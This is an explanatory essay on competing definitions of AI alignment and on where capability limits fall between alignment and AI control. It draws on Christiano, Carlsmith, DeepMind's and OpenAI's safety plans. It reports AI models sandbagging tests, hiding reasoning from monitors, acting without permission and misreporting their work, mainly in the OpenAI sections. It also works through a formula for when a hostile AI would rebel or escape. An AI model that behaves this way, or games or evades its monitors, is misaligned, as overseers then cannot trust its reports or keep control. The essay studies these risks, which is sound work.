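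Dai agreed that separating motivation from competence was useful. His stronger objection was that it moved urgent problems out of "alignment" and made them look less important. An AI with good intentions could give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment couldn't keep up. It could also sincerely try to help with a moral question and produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. He wanted alignment research to include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation.

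Christiano had originally written that he preferred the narrower definition partly because the broader one included problems that seemed much less urgent. In reply to Dai, he said he shouldn't have written this, because it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. But he still wanted a separate name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want, so that people could discuss it and compare it with other problems.

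His concession also applies to limiting an AI's abilities. If a definition shouldn't decide which research is urgent, the decision to pursue or fund work on the hostile but weak AI shouldn't depend on whether "alignment" includes it. Yudkowsky uses his bridge comparison to make the stronger claim that people should treat getting good outcomes and building the AI as one problem. That supports designing limits into an AI from the start, but engineers can do this whether or not they call it alignment.

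The two sides came close to a compromise. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for AI that has good consequences and "AI alignment" for the narrower problem. Dai thought this was the best choice if one ignored past usage, and would have accepted it if everyone could switch. Christiano suspected that MIRI would find "beneficial AI" too broad. Bensinger had told him that he wanted a term that kept attention on designing and engineering AI systems, rather than on debates about bad actors or ordinary moral philosophy. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition of alignment also covers those topics.

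The broad definition has survived these arguments. *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky's entry now on LessWrong, still had the Arbital wording when editors last updated it in February 2025.

### Karnofsky, Byrnes and Ngo

Some writers have included capability limits under alignment without arguing about the word. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed "limited AI" as one of three main hopes, along with reading an AI's "digital brain" and having AI systems check one another. He compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child might be able to limit the manager's knowledge or authority and still have a well-run company.

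Karnofsky's limited AI includes several kinds of limit. A narrow AI that can help with alignment research but doesn't understand human psychology and can't manipulate people is limited in its capabilities. An AI that cares only about the next few hours, or has aims it can easily satisfy, is limited in its goals and may be as capable as any other AI. He expected unlimited systems to become more powerful eventually, but hoped that limited ones could first do much of the research needed to make the others safe. So the title of his post doesn't necessarily mean that he considered a limited AI aligned, since he may have seen it as a way to reach alignment.

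Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, proposed a different name for the same methods in *Branding*. He recommended "AGI safety" as the general term (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle the wide range of tasks people can), covering boxing, AI limited to particular tasks, AI that looks only a short way ahead, and even forecasting. "AI alignment" would then refer only to value alignment. He added that an AI aligned with human values shouldn't simply copy them. For example, if people value love, the AI should help them fall in love rather than fall in love itself.

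Byrnes thought that engineers, officials and military leaders already understood the word "safety", whereas "alignment" meant nothing to them at first. One reader replied that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders disliked the word. Byrnes's other reason, which doesn't depend on the audience, was that the field needs a name for useful work that isn't exactly alignment. His scheme gives capability constraints their own category without implying that the AI has good values.

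Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, started from the problem that "alignment" describes AIs better than it describes research. Research is hard to classify by its effects because the same work often makes an AI both more aligned and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This makes the model both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are likely, and therefore about which effects are good.

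Ngo proposed judging research by two features. The first is how much it focuses on the worst thing a model might do rather than its average performance. The second is how much it tries to understand the model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it. Scientific work that studies only a model's behaviour ranks lower on the second feature, and engineering that simply tries to make a model work ranks lower still. Ngo counted work that scores high on both features as alignment research. An example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. He counted making models bigger as capabilities research because it scores low on both.

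Ngo gave AI control the highest rating for its focus on the worst case, but placed it among studies of behaviour, one step away from the best examples of alignment research. He rated human feedback training lower, as engineering with only a moderate focus on the worst case. So on his scale, guarding against a hostile AI can be closer to alignment research than a standard method for making an AI want to help.

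One reader preferred to define alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AIs aligned. Ngo answered that people would then have to know a researcher's motives before they could classify the work. He didn't know how much of Chris Olah's interpretability research came from concern about alignment and how much from curiosity about neural networks, but he didn't think the answer should affect how the research was classified.

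### Four projects, four definitions

The table applies these definitions to three examples from the 2024 thread (the air gap, the AI inept at deception, and the hostile but weak AI) and to an AI trained to have good motives. A "yes" means the project counts as alignment research. Most of the verdicts are inferences, but Christiano and Byrnes explicitly excluded boxing, which includes air gaps.

| Project | Yudkowsky: running the AI produces good outcomes | Christiano: the AI is trying to do what its operator wants | Byrnes: the AI's values are aligned | Ngo: the research studies worst cases and cognition |
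|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Unclear. It may improve outcomes, but it isn't part of building the AI. | No. It leaves the AI's motives as they were. | No. Boxing belongs to AGI safety. | Partly. It prepares for the worst case but doesn't explain how the AI thinks. |
| AI inept at deception | Yes, if it works. The AI's design would let people use it safely for valuable work. | No. The project changes an ability, not a motive. | No. Limiting a skill doesn't give the AI better values. | Depends on the method. Finding out how the network deceives counts for more than withholding data and testing the result. |
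| Hostile but weak AI | Yes, if the AI does useful work and stays weak. The definition doesn't require good motives. | No. The AI wants to harm its operators. | No. The AI's values are hostile. | Depends on the method. The project assumes a hostile AI, but may or may not study its cognition. |
| AI trained to have good motives | Yes, if the AI is also competent enough to avoid serious harm. | Yes, if its good motives include doing what the operator wants. | Yes. The training aims directly at the AI's values. | Depends on the method. Ordinary feedback training scores low, while studying how a network forms its goals scores high. |

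Under Yudkowsky's definition, whether work counts as alignment research depends on results that nobody knows while the research is going on. If developers make an AI weak, use it safely for two years and then lose control of it after an upgrade, they might say that their work was alignment research until the upgrade, or that it never was. It seems more sensible to classify research by its intended outcome, as Bensinger did.

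Christiano's definition is clearest about the air gap and less clear about an AI with good motives whose operator wants something terrible. If that AI refused to help, it wouldn't be trying to do what its operator wants. It would pass Byrnes's test and fail Christiano's, unless "what the operator wants" means what the operator would want after careful thought. Christiano did intend an idealised sense of "want", but he admitted that working out exactly what it means was part of the problem.

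Whether a project counts as alignment research under Ngo's definition often depends on how the researchers will carry it out. Two teams could make the same hostile AI equally weak in different ways. One might leave computer security out of the AI's training data and then check that the AI fails at hacking. The other might find out how the network represents plans and show that it can no longer form a long one. The second team's work would be closer to alignment research on Ngo's scale, even if the resulting systems were equally safe.

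Christiano also noted that alignment becomes hard to talk about when an AI has very little ability. If an assistant can't recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. Whether a weakened AI can be called misaligned therefore depends on how developers weaken it. A system that knows who its operators are and wants them dead, but can't plan an attack, is clearly misaligned. A system trained without any knowledge of people might not know that it had operators. It could still damage anything that got in the way of its work, but it would be hard to say that it was trying to harm its operators or to help them.

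## How safety plans of 2025 and 2026 classify capability limits

AI companies publish plans that sort their safety measures into groups, and these groups show where a company puts capability limits even if it never defines alignment. Google DeepMind released a long plan of this kind in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Its first author, Rohin Shah, had earlier welcomed Christiano's separation of an AI's motivation from its competence.

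### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues' plan addresses AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see nothing that would stop AI at the human level, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. Because they are planning for such capable AI, any weakness that protects people from it would have to be limited to particular abilities.

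The plan sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. In misuse, a user tells the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A mistake is harm that the AI doesn't foresee, and structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

Read literally, this definition of misalignment excludes a hostile AI that never manages to harm anyone. But Shah and colleagues also discuss how to limit harm "even if the model is misaligned", which treats misalignment as a property of the model that may or may not lead to harm. In that usage, a hostile AI that is too weak to do harm is still misaligned.

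DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. One is training, which is meant to ensure that the model "does not pursue misaligned goals". Developers look for reliable ways to judge the model's work, with help from other AI systems when people can't judge it unaided. They train the model on those judgments and work out which situations the judgments must cover for the model to behave well everywhere.

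The other line of defence is a set of measures in the system around the model, which should prevent severe harm if the training fails. Researchers often call this "AI control". Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat a clerk it suspects of fraud. The bank can keep the clerk out of the vault (access control) and check every transaction (monitoring), but neither measure makes the clerk less capable.

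### Where weakening the model would fall

Training changes the model in order to give it acceptable goals, while AI control changes the model's surroundings and doesn't depend on its goals. Weakening the model falls between them. If developers removed the materials designer's knowledge of computer networks, for example, they would be changing the model itself, as in training, but they would be doing it to limit the harm the model could do whatever its goals, as in AI control.

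Shah and colleagues discuss removing a capability, but as a defence against misuse. They list "capability suppression" next to training a model to refuse harmful requests. They write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but has "so far remained elusive technically" and may damage too many beneficial uses. They are referring to unlearning rather than data filtering.

Suppression would also protect people from a hostile model. A model that doesn't know how to attack a power station can't attack one itself or help a criminal do so. Shah and colleagues allow for this, warning that their risk areas overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. They expect defences from both areas to be useful in such cases.

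Evidence that a model is weak is harder to reuse. DeepMind wants developers to support their claims with safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". One of DeepMind's safety cases against misuse is based on the model's inability. Developers choose tasks that represent a dangerous skill, decide what score would make misuse possible, and test the model. If it scores lower, they argue that it needs no further safeguards. In this case, the developers have found that the model is weak without having done anything to weaken it.

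This argument depends on the model having done its best on the test, which is a much safer assumption when the danger comes from a criminal user than when it comes from the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, could deliberately underperform in a test without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. That doesn't show that Astra holds back when nobody asks it to. But if a model can fail convincingly and its goals are in doubt, a low score is poor evidence that it is weak.

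Making an AI weaker in general would also increase the risk of mistakes, another of the risks DeepMind lists. Shah and colleagues name better capabilities as one remedy for mistakes. They describe an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A less capable AI would probably miss more problems like this, which is another reason to remove only particular skills.

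DeepMind also wants to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. An AI that could have broken into a power station might fail once the station's software is patched, even though nobody has changed the AI or restricted its access. So whether an AI is too weak to succeed depends partly on the defences it faces.

### OpenAI's alignment, containment and monitoring

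OpenAI decides how much protection a model needs by testing its capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as capability that could open new ones. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Neither threshold requires OpenAI to reduce the model's capabilities.

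OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2026 to a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access.

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing reached outside systems without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused new model training for two weeks after one such incident. In August, OpenAI described three safeguards that reinforce one another. According to the summary in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026), monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes a model less likely to do something harmful or forbidden, and security measures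 restrict what it can reach or change. These security measures, such as stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions, are containment.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

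The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* groups OpenAI's proposed guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding a model that completes its tasks by cheating, and track whether it recognises when it is being tested. For containment, they should use models from the training run to attack the isolated environments and find gaps. For monitoring, they should have a live system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run.

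None of these measures is meant to make the model less capable. This is understandable because the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which developers use largely to make models better at their tasks. A deployment plan would have more room for capability constraints, since developers could remove a skill that most users don't need.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from training to release. It said that OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain about a model's alignment, and that alignment matters more once the model has wider access. OpenAI couldn't yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm, so it used security and isolation "to restrict what they can access and do".

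The methods were again containment, though the words "and do" might suggest a capability constraint. OpenAI trained its frontier models without live internet access, in environments that limited their privileges. It also had teams of its strongest models try to break out. Weak models would be of little use for this, so OpenAI relied on high capability to test its containment.

The company had also built a system called Control Room to track and stop AI workloads. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the system can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and a September pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models lasted 11 days. A pause delays new abilities without removing those a model already has.

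### A refusal is not an inability

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of developing attacks from known flaws.

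The standard release of Astra refuses the more advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features.

OpenAI notes that its published cyber results reflect Astra's abilities with special access for defenders, not its default settings, so someone who had used only the standard release might underestimate its hacking skill. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. This limits how much of its computer security knowledge Astra will share with those users, but doesn't reduce the knowledge itself.

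Refusals can also fail under jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not refuse the other 8.5%. A model without the skill could agree to every request and still give an attacker nothing useful. The 8.5% doesn't measure how many real attacks would succeed, because OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including software that looks for signs of abuse.

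Refusal training shapes a model's motivation, because it changes what the model is willing to do for people. If it works, it produces a capable AI that declines to help criminals, which is very different from a hostile AI that lacks the ability to hurt anyone. Someone who stole a copy of Astra could try to train the refusals away without having to teach the model anything about hacking.

Refusals also give little protection from the model itself. A hostile model could refuse to help any criminal and still use its skill for its own purposes. Limiting access to a group of testers leaves the same gap, because the testers' version and the copies that OpenAI runs internally still have the skill. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, and it points out that the model could act without authorisation during development as well as after release.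 It relies on alignment to prevent such actions, with monitoring that can detect and stop the model as a second layer.

### Why OpenAI released one Astra and held back the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its Critical cyber capability, partly because it judged the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and planted targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether they would attack those instead. Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

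OpenAI called alignment its "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. It described monitoring as an additional layer that "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase".

These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model that suspected a trap might also leave the planted targets alone. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so, and the company has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. Still, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the tester is less able to see why the model behaved well.

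Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

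Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capability. OpenAI didn't plan to weaken the model either, and hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

Critical hacking ability led OpenAI to add safeguards, while poor results on alignment tests led it to cancel a release. But Astra's hacking ability was one reason OpenAI demanded better alignment, so the two considerations weren't independent. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that misleads customers about its work is a worse product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

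OpenAI's next steps suggest that it did not generally want to keep its models poor at hacking. On 5 November, its *Safety* news page listed a new product, GPT-6 Cyber, under a title about progress on "aligned cybersecurity agents". The company was trying to make a dangerous skill safe to use, which is the opposite of removing the skill to make a hostile model safe.

### A ceiling for superintelligence

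On 30 November, however, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

In the 2024 exchange, keeping an AI weak was a way to cope with its bad intentions. Altman and Brockman want a limit even if the AI's intentions are good. Their concern resembles Wei Dai's worry that a well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their moral judgment could develop. If they are right, limiting capability would still be necessary even if alignment succeeded.

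But their limit wouldn't necessarily make a hostile AI harmless. They would let it rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, and it could still allow AI more intelligent than people. A hostile system only slightly more intelligent than its operators might well succeed against them. Companies would keep to the limit mainly by not building stronger systems, which has more in common with a slowdown than with removing knowledge or skills from a model. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expected monitoring and alignment to be what holds progress back in the immediate term, and the question of a ceiling to come soon afterwards.

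OpenAI proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, which it called "our closest approximation of model IQ", and on other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

This measure has practical problems. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published, and the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

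A single general score would also be a poor guide to whether an AI is too weak to carry out a hostile plan. The materials designer might predict ordinary text badly, because it knows little about people, but could still design a part that cracks a year later. The other evaluations would have to find such dangerous strengths.

### Alignment and control in a textbook

DeepMind and OpenAI are useful to compare because they build leading models and explain how they sort their safeguards. But two companies don't represent the field, which also includes governments, universities and small nonprofits. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might infer. The interviews weren't a representative sample and included nobody from MIRI, where Bensinger works.

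A textbook shows which definitions newcomers learn. *Definitions*, from the textbook of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, distinguishes alignment from control, citing Christiano's 2018 post. The table compares its wording with that of the two companies.

| Source | Wording | Where capability limits fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind | Training should ensure that the model "does not pursue misaligned goals" | Removing a dangerous skill appears among the defences against misuse |
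| OpenAI's August safeguards, as summarised by Help Net Security | Alignment "reduces the likelihood of harmful or unauthorized actions" | Security measures limit access, and no safeguard consists of weakening the model |
| OpenAI's November proposal | "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" | Shared safety standards, which would apply even to perfectly aligned AI |
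| CeSIA | Alignment puts an AI "in harmony with the intentions, values, and goals of its human operators or designers" | Probably control, which covers ways to "manage and restrain" an AI that acts against human interests |

CeSIA's definition of alignment covers an AI's decision-making as well as its behaviour. A hostile but weak AI might behave acceptably, but its decisions would still serve a hostile goal, so it wouldn't count as aligned. Limiting capability fits CeSIA's definition of control better, though not perfectly. CeSIA describes alignment as preventing a difference in preferences "by design", and control as dealing with the consequences "after the fact". Data filtering resembles alignment in that it is part of a model's design and happens before the model has any preferences. But it serves the purpose of control, because it limits what a model with hostile preferences could do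 without preventing those preferences.

Some AI safety writers explicitly include efforts to restrict an AI's capabilities in their definition of "AI control". They define alignment as the technical problem of getting highly capable AI to produce all the outcomes its creators want, and no others. Like Yudkowsky's, this definition is about outcomes, yet these writers still classify capability limits as control. So even researchers who define alignment by its results may not count work on keeping a hostile AI weak as alignment research.

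## Joe Carlsmith's account: safety through motives and safety through options

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from what people would achieve by solving the alignment problem, rather than from what an aligned AI is like, as most of the definitions so far do. He deliberately leaves the AI's motives out of the definition.

On Carlsmith's account, people have solved the alignment problem if they have built superintelligent agents, avoided a loss of control, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to "elicit" the agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

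An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping. In a loss of control, rogue AIs become the most powerful force in the world, and people lose their influence or their lives. This could involve many AIs with different aims going rogue separately. Carlsmith doesn't count it as a loss of control if people voluntarily hand power to AIs, although that could still turn out badly.

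Access to the benefits means some people could use superintelligence to cure diseases or end poverty, whether or not they choose to. Even a dictatorship that used it mainly for bad purposes could have solved the alignment problem in this sense.

Eliciting an ability means getting the performance the AI would give if it tried its hardest to do a task in the desired way. An AI might try its hardest because it shares its operators' values, or because rebellion would fail and good work gets it more of what it wants. Suppose the materials designer had a superintelligent successor that still wanted to get rid of its operators. If no plot had a real chance of succeeding, and the AI therefore did its best work on alloys, medicines and anything else people asked for, its developers would have solved the problem as Carlsmith defines it, though the AI would still be misaligned under Christiano's definition.

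In notes from autumn 2024, an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith called his definition "somewhat deviant" because it allowed for people who had only ever controlled their superintelligences and got useful work out of them, even if those systems didn't share their values. He thought that asking for AI "aligned" in some richer sense was partly unclear and partly too ambitious. Asking for this tends to bring in the much harder task of building an AI that people would trust with any amount of power.

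Iason Gabriel suggested that "control" might be a better name for the part of the definition that Carlsmith calls "safety". Carlsmith saw the point, but noted that some people take "control" to mean that an AI has no option of causing a catastrophe, whereas safety in his sense can come from a combination of an AI's options and its motives.

### Solving the problem, handling it and avoiding it

A hostile AI that is merely weak, such as Bensinger's would-be killer that is too dumb to succeed, doesn't meet the definition, because a superintelligence would excel at planning, persuasion and hacking. In Carlsmith's terms, developers who build only such weak systems have avoided the alignment problem, as the world is currently doing, because nobody has built a superintelligent agent.

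Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem a "victory" if people stay in control and get the main benefits by other means. They might use AI agents that are only somewhat better than humans but run fast, AI with very uneven abilities, or human minds enhanced by technology. These routes could be slower or more expensive. If people stay in control but give up the main benefits, he calls the outcome a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

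Carlsmith places handling the problem between avoiding it and solving it. People who handle the problem have built superintelligent agents and kept control of them, but cannot safely elicit most of the benefits the agents could provide. A laboratory would be in this position if it considered its superintelligence too risky to use for anything but mathematics.

Bensinger and Carlsmith therefore agree that a solution can leave an AI with bad motives, but they differ on how capable the AI must be. Bensinger asked only for AI capable enough for ambitious work. For Carlsmith, research on the hostile but weak AI could succeed completely without solving the alignment problem. It could still help solve it, because he regards AI short of superintelligence as "a key source of hope" for making later systems safe.

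His definition is less demanding in other respects. It doesn't require that people can safely build still stronger AI, that they can keep up with reckless competitors, or that they stay safe forever. One developer could solve the problem even if another developer's rogue AI had escaped and was about to take over. Carlsmith also rejects "complete alignment", the demand that an AI fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. That demand makes sense to people who assume that nothing can contain a superintelligence or correct it later, and that its values must therefore be exactly right from the start. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, and he thinks that limiting a superintelligence's options probably has some role.

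### Motives, options and the place of a capability limit

Carlsmith's second essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can choose. This resembles Bostrom's distinction between motivation selection and capability control. Carlsmith points out that societies use both methods against crime, teaching children that stealing is wrong and making theft difficult. He thinks writers on alignment have focused too much on the extremes of AI that would be safe with any options and safeguards that would hold against any motives.

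In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the seventh essay in the series, Carlsmith further divides option control into two parts. Developers can restrict an AI's rogue options by removing them or making them less likely to succeed. They can also change its incentives in other ways, mainly by making cooperation more attractive. Incentives fit more easily into this scheme than into Bostrom's, because a reward improves one of the AI's options.

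An AI's rogue options depend on its capabilities and its environment. Capability constraint restricts those options by limiting the AI's capabilities, and containment restricts them by controlling its environment. The environment includes the rest of the world, so stronger defences in society also restrict rogue options.

Carlsmith's category of capability control includes measuring what an AI can do, predicting its abilities from its training data and size, and removing knowledge through unlearning. Developers can also avoid training an AI on tasks or information they want to keep from it. He warns that the AI may acquire the ability anyway, by generalising from other skills or inferring the missing facts from other data. Bostrom had the same worry about data deprivation.

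Some constraints take effect before an AI compares its options. To rebel in the way Carlsmith has in mind, it must be able to make plans and stick to them, care about results far enough in the future, and think of going rogue. The original materials designer loses track of a plan after a few steps, so it may fail the planning condition. Bensinger's nanotechnology AI is too socially inept to think of deceiving anyone, so it never considers rebelling that way.

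Carlsmith thinks it matters why an AI doesn't consider a rogue plan. A decent employee who has never thought of embezzling would reject the idea at once, whereas a sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour would do it if the idea came up. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on an AI like the sociopath, because people are then safe only as long as it keeps making a mistake by its own standards.

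### When a hostile AI would rebel: an illustration

When an AI can plan and has thought of rebelling, Carlsmith compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live under a false name in another country. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

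A small calculation shows how such factors combine. The formula and the numbers are an illustration and don't come from Carlsmith, whose framework doesn't require an AI to calculate so strictly. Let *p* be the AI's own estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. *W* is the value to the AI of a successful rebellion, *F* the value of a failed one, and *C* the value of cooperating. The AI rebels if the average value of trying is higher than the value of cooperating:

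*p·W + (1 − p)·F > C*

The left side equals *F + p·(W − F)*. Subtracting *F* from both sides and dividing by *W − F*, which is positive as long as the AI prefers success to failure, gives the threshold above which it rebels:

*p\* = (C − F) / (W − F)*

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 5. The threshold is 5/100, so the AI rebels if it thinks its chance of success is above 5%. If its operators make cooperation worth 20, the threshold rises to 20%. Reducing the value of success to 25 while cooperation stays at 5 has the same effect, because 5/25 is also 20%.

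*W* includes whatever the AI dislikes about the route to power. Carlsmith prefers to list this "inhibition" separately from "ambition", the AI's desire for the power itself, because he thinks firm rules such as "don't lie" could matter a great deal. But in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), where he first set out the framework, he allows readers to merge the two.

If cooperation is worth more to the AI than successful rebellion, the threshold is above 100%, and the AI won't rebel even if it is certain to win. The most ambitious form of motivation control aims for this. At the other extreme, an AI that expects to be no better off by cooperating than by rebelling and failing has a threshold of zero or less, so any chance of success is enough for it to rebel. An AI whose operators are about to delete it might be in that position.

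The formula also helps explain the classic argument that almost any goal could lead to a takeover. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world to be extra sure it has. Such an AI gains very little by taking over. If cooperation is worth 99 to it and success 100, with failure again at 0, it rebels only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. As Carlsmith points out, the argument depends on an AI so powerful that it can take over with almost no effort or risk. For weaker systems, what they want and what they could lose matter much more.

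| Strategy | Example | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability constraint | Leave computer security out of the training data | Lowers the real chance of success, and *p* if the AI is aware of its weakness |
| Containment | Disconnect the AI from outside networks | Lowers the real chance of success, and *p* if the AI is aware of its confinement |
| Shrinking the prize | Keep little computing power where the AI could seize it | Lowers *W* |
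| Rewarding cooperation | Promise the AI computing time for its own projects | Raises *C* |
| Deterrence | Threaten to punish a failed rebellion | Lowers *F* |
| Motivation shaping | Train the AI to care less about power, mind lying more, or like its work better | Lowers *W* or raises *C* |

Capability constraint and containment are meant to keep the AI's chances of success below the existing threshold, while the other strategies change the threshold itself. An AI with a threshold of 5% has to be much weaker, relative to the defences it faces, than one with a threshold of 20%, so developers who can raise the threshold may be able to let an AI be more capable.

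### The price of cooperation

Carlsmith notes that a reward works only if it improves the AI's best cooperative option more than its best rogue option. Suppose the operators give the AI something worth 15 that it keeps whatever it does. The value of cooperating rises from 5 to 20, but the value of going rogue also rises, from 100 to 115 if the AI succeeds and from 0 to 15 if it fails. The threshold chance of success for going rogue is (20 − 15)/(115 − 15), which is still 5%.

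The AI must also believe the offer. If it sees a one-in-three chance that its operators will deliver a reward worth 15, the reward adds 5 to the value of cooperation, and the threshold rises only to 10%. Developers often give AI systems false information to test how they behave, which may make a real offer harder to believe.

A stronger AI also needs a larger reward to cooperate. If success is worth 100 to an AI and failure is worth 0, an AI that expects to succeed half the time will cooperate only if cooperation is worth at least 50. For an AI that always wants more resources, that could mean a large share of the world's wealth. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs that want things soon or are satisfied with a limited amount. He is also more hopeful about weak AIs than strong ones, since a sufficiently dominant AI could take whatever people offered it.

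Deterrence also works in theory. If the threat of punishment lowers the value of failure from 0 to −20, the threshold rises from 5% to about 21%. But Carlsmith advises great caution about threats, because he thinks AIs may have interests that matter morally and fears that a world in which powerful agents threaten one another could go worse than almost any other. He says that nearly all the methods he discusses would raise serious moral questions if AIs can be wronged. That would include keeping a hostile AI weak and making it work.

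### What the AI believes and what would happen

The *p* in the formula is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, so it determines whether the AI tries to rebel but not whether the rebellion succeeds. In the 2024 version of the framework, Carlsmith assumes that this estimate is at least decently accurate. That assumption is reasonable for a superintelligence, but less so for an AI that its developers have deliberately made weak.

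Suppose the materials designer will try to get rid of its operators if it thinks its chance of success is above 5%. Its real chance is 0.1%, but it believes the chance is 10%, so it will try and almost certainly fail. A system that isn't capable enough to find a working plan may also be unable to recognise that its plan won't work. Bensinger's expectation that a hostile but weak AI would have to work with people therefore holds only if the AI recognises how weak it is.

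A failed attempt can still do harm, because failure in the formula means only that the AI doesn't gain the power it wanted. The designer might make a furnace explode and kill two people before somebody switched it off. To make such a system safe, its developers have to limit both its chances of success and the damage a failed attempt could do.

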